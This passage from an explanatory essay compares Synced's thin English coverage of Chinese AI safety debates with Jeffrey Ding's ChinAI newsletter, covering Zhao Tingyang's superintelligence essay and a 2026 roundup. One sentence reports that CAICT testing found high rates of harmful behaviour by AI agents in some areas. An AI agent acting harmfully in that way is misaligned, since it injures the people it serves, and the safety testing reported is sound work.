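English readers learn very little from Synced about how people in China argue over AI safety. No known Synced article is mainly about extinction risk or about a Chinese group working on alignment. Around the end of 2020 Synced compiled a list of AI rules and proposals from around the world, but its known stories on Chinese policy are mostly about industry. In early 2021, for example, it reported Shanghai's plan to become a centre for electric and self-driving vehicles. The arguments it covered among researchers were often American. In the winter of 2017–18 it reported on a Google researcher who had called machine learning "alchemy", and on the angry response to Gary Marcus's criticism of deep learning.

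This was a missed opportunity, because Synced's parent company was unusually well placed to explain Chinese views. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) summarises the researcher Jeffrey Ding's observation that nearly all major Western AI research was immediately translated into Chinese, while little went the other way. Jiqizhixin helped bring Western research to Chinese readers, but Synced did much less to bring Chinese work to English readers, at least on safety.

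Ding's own newsletter, ChinAI, goes into more detail than Synced. Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, told a McKinsey podcast that each issue usually contained a full translation of a Chinese article, white paper or blog post. He devoted one early issue entirely to an essay on the risks of superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, Ding described the essay as particularly important. English readers can follow Zhao's argument at length in ChinAI, while Synced's closest equivalent is Tse's one sentence about Yao.

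ChinAI also draws on a wider range of writers and includes material that would not fit easily into a summary of a research paper. A roundup from summer 2026 previews ten Chinese articles and lets readers vote on which one Ding should translate. One reports that CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, tested the safety of AI agents and found high rates of harmful behaviour in some areas. In another, a researcher at Xiamen University argues that American AI companies have become almost like states and that China should keep its own companies from gaining such power.

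None of those ten articles came from Jiqizhixin, but Ding has published more than 360 issues of ChinAI and may have used its work in others. One person chooses ChinAI's articles, and an issue can't explain a new model in as much technical detail as Synced's article on Astra. Readers who want to know what a Chinese laboratory has built may well learn more from Synced, but ChinAI is the better source for Chinese arguments about whether such systems are safe.
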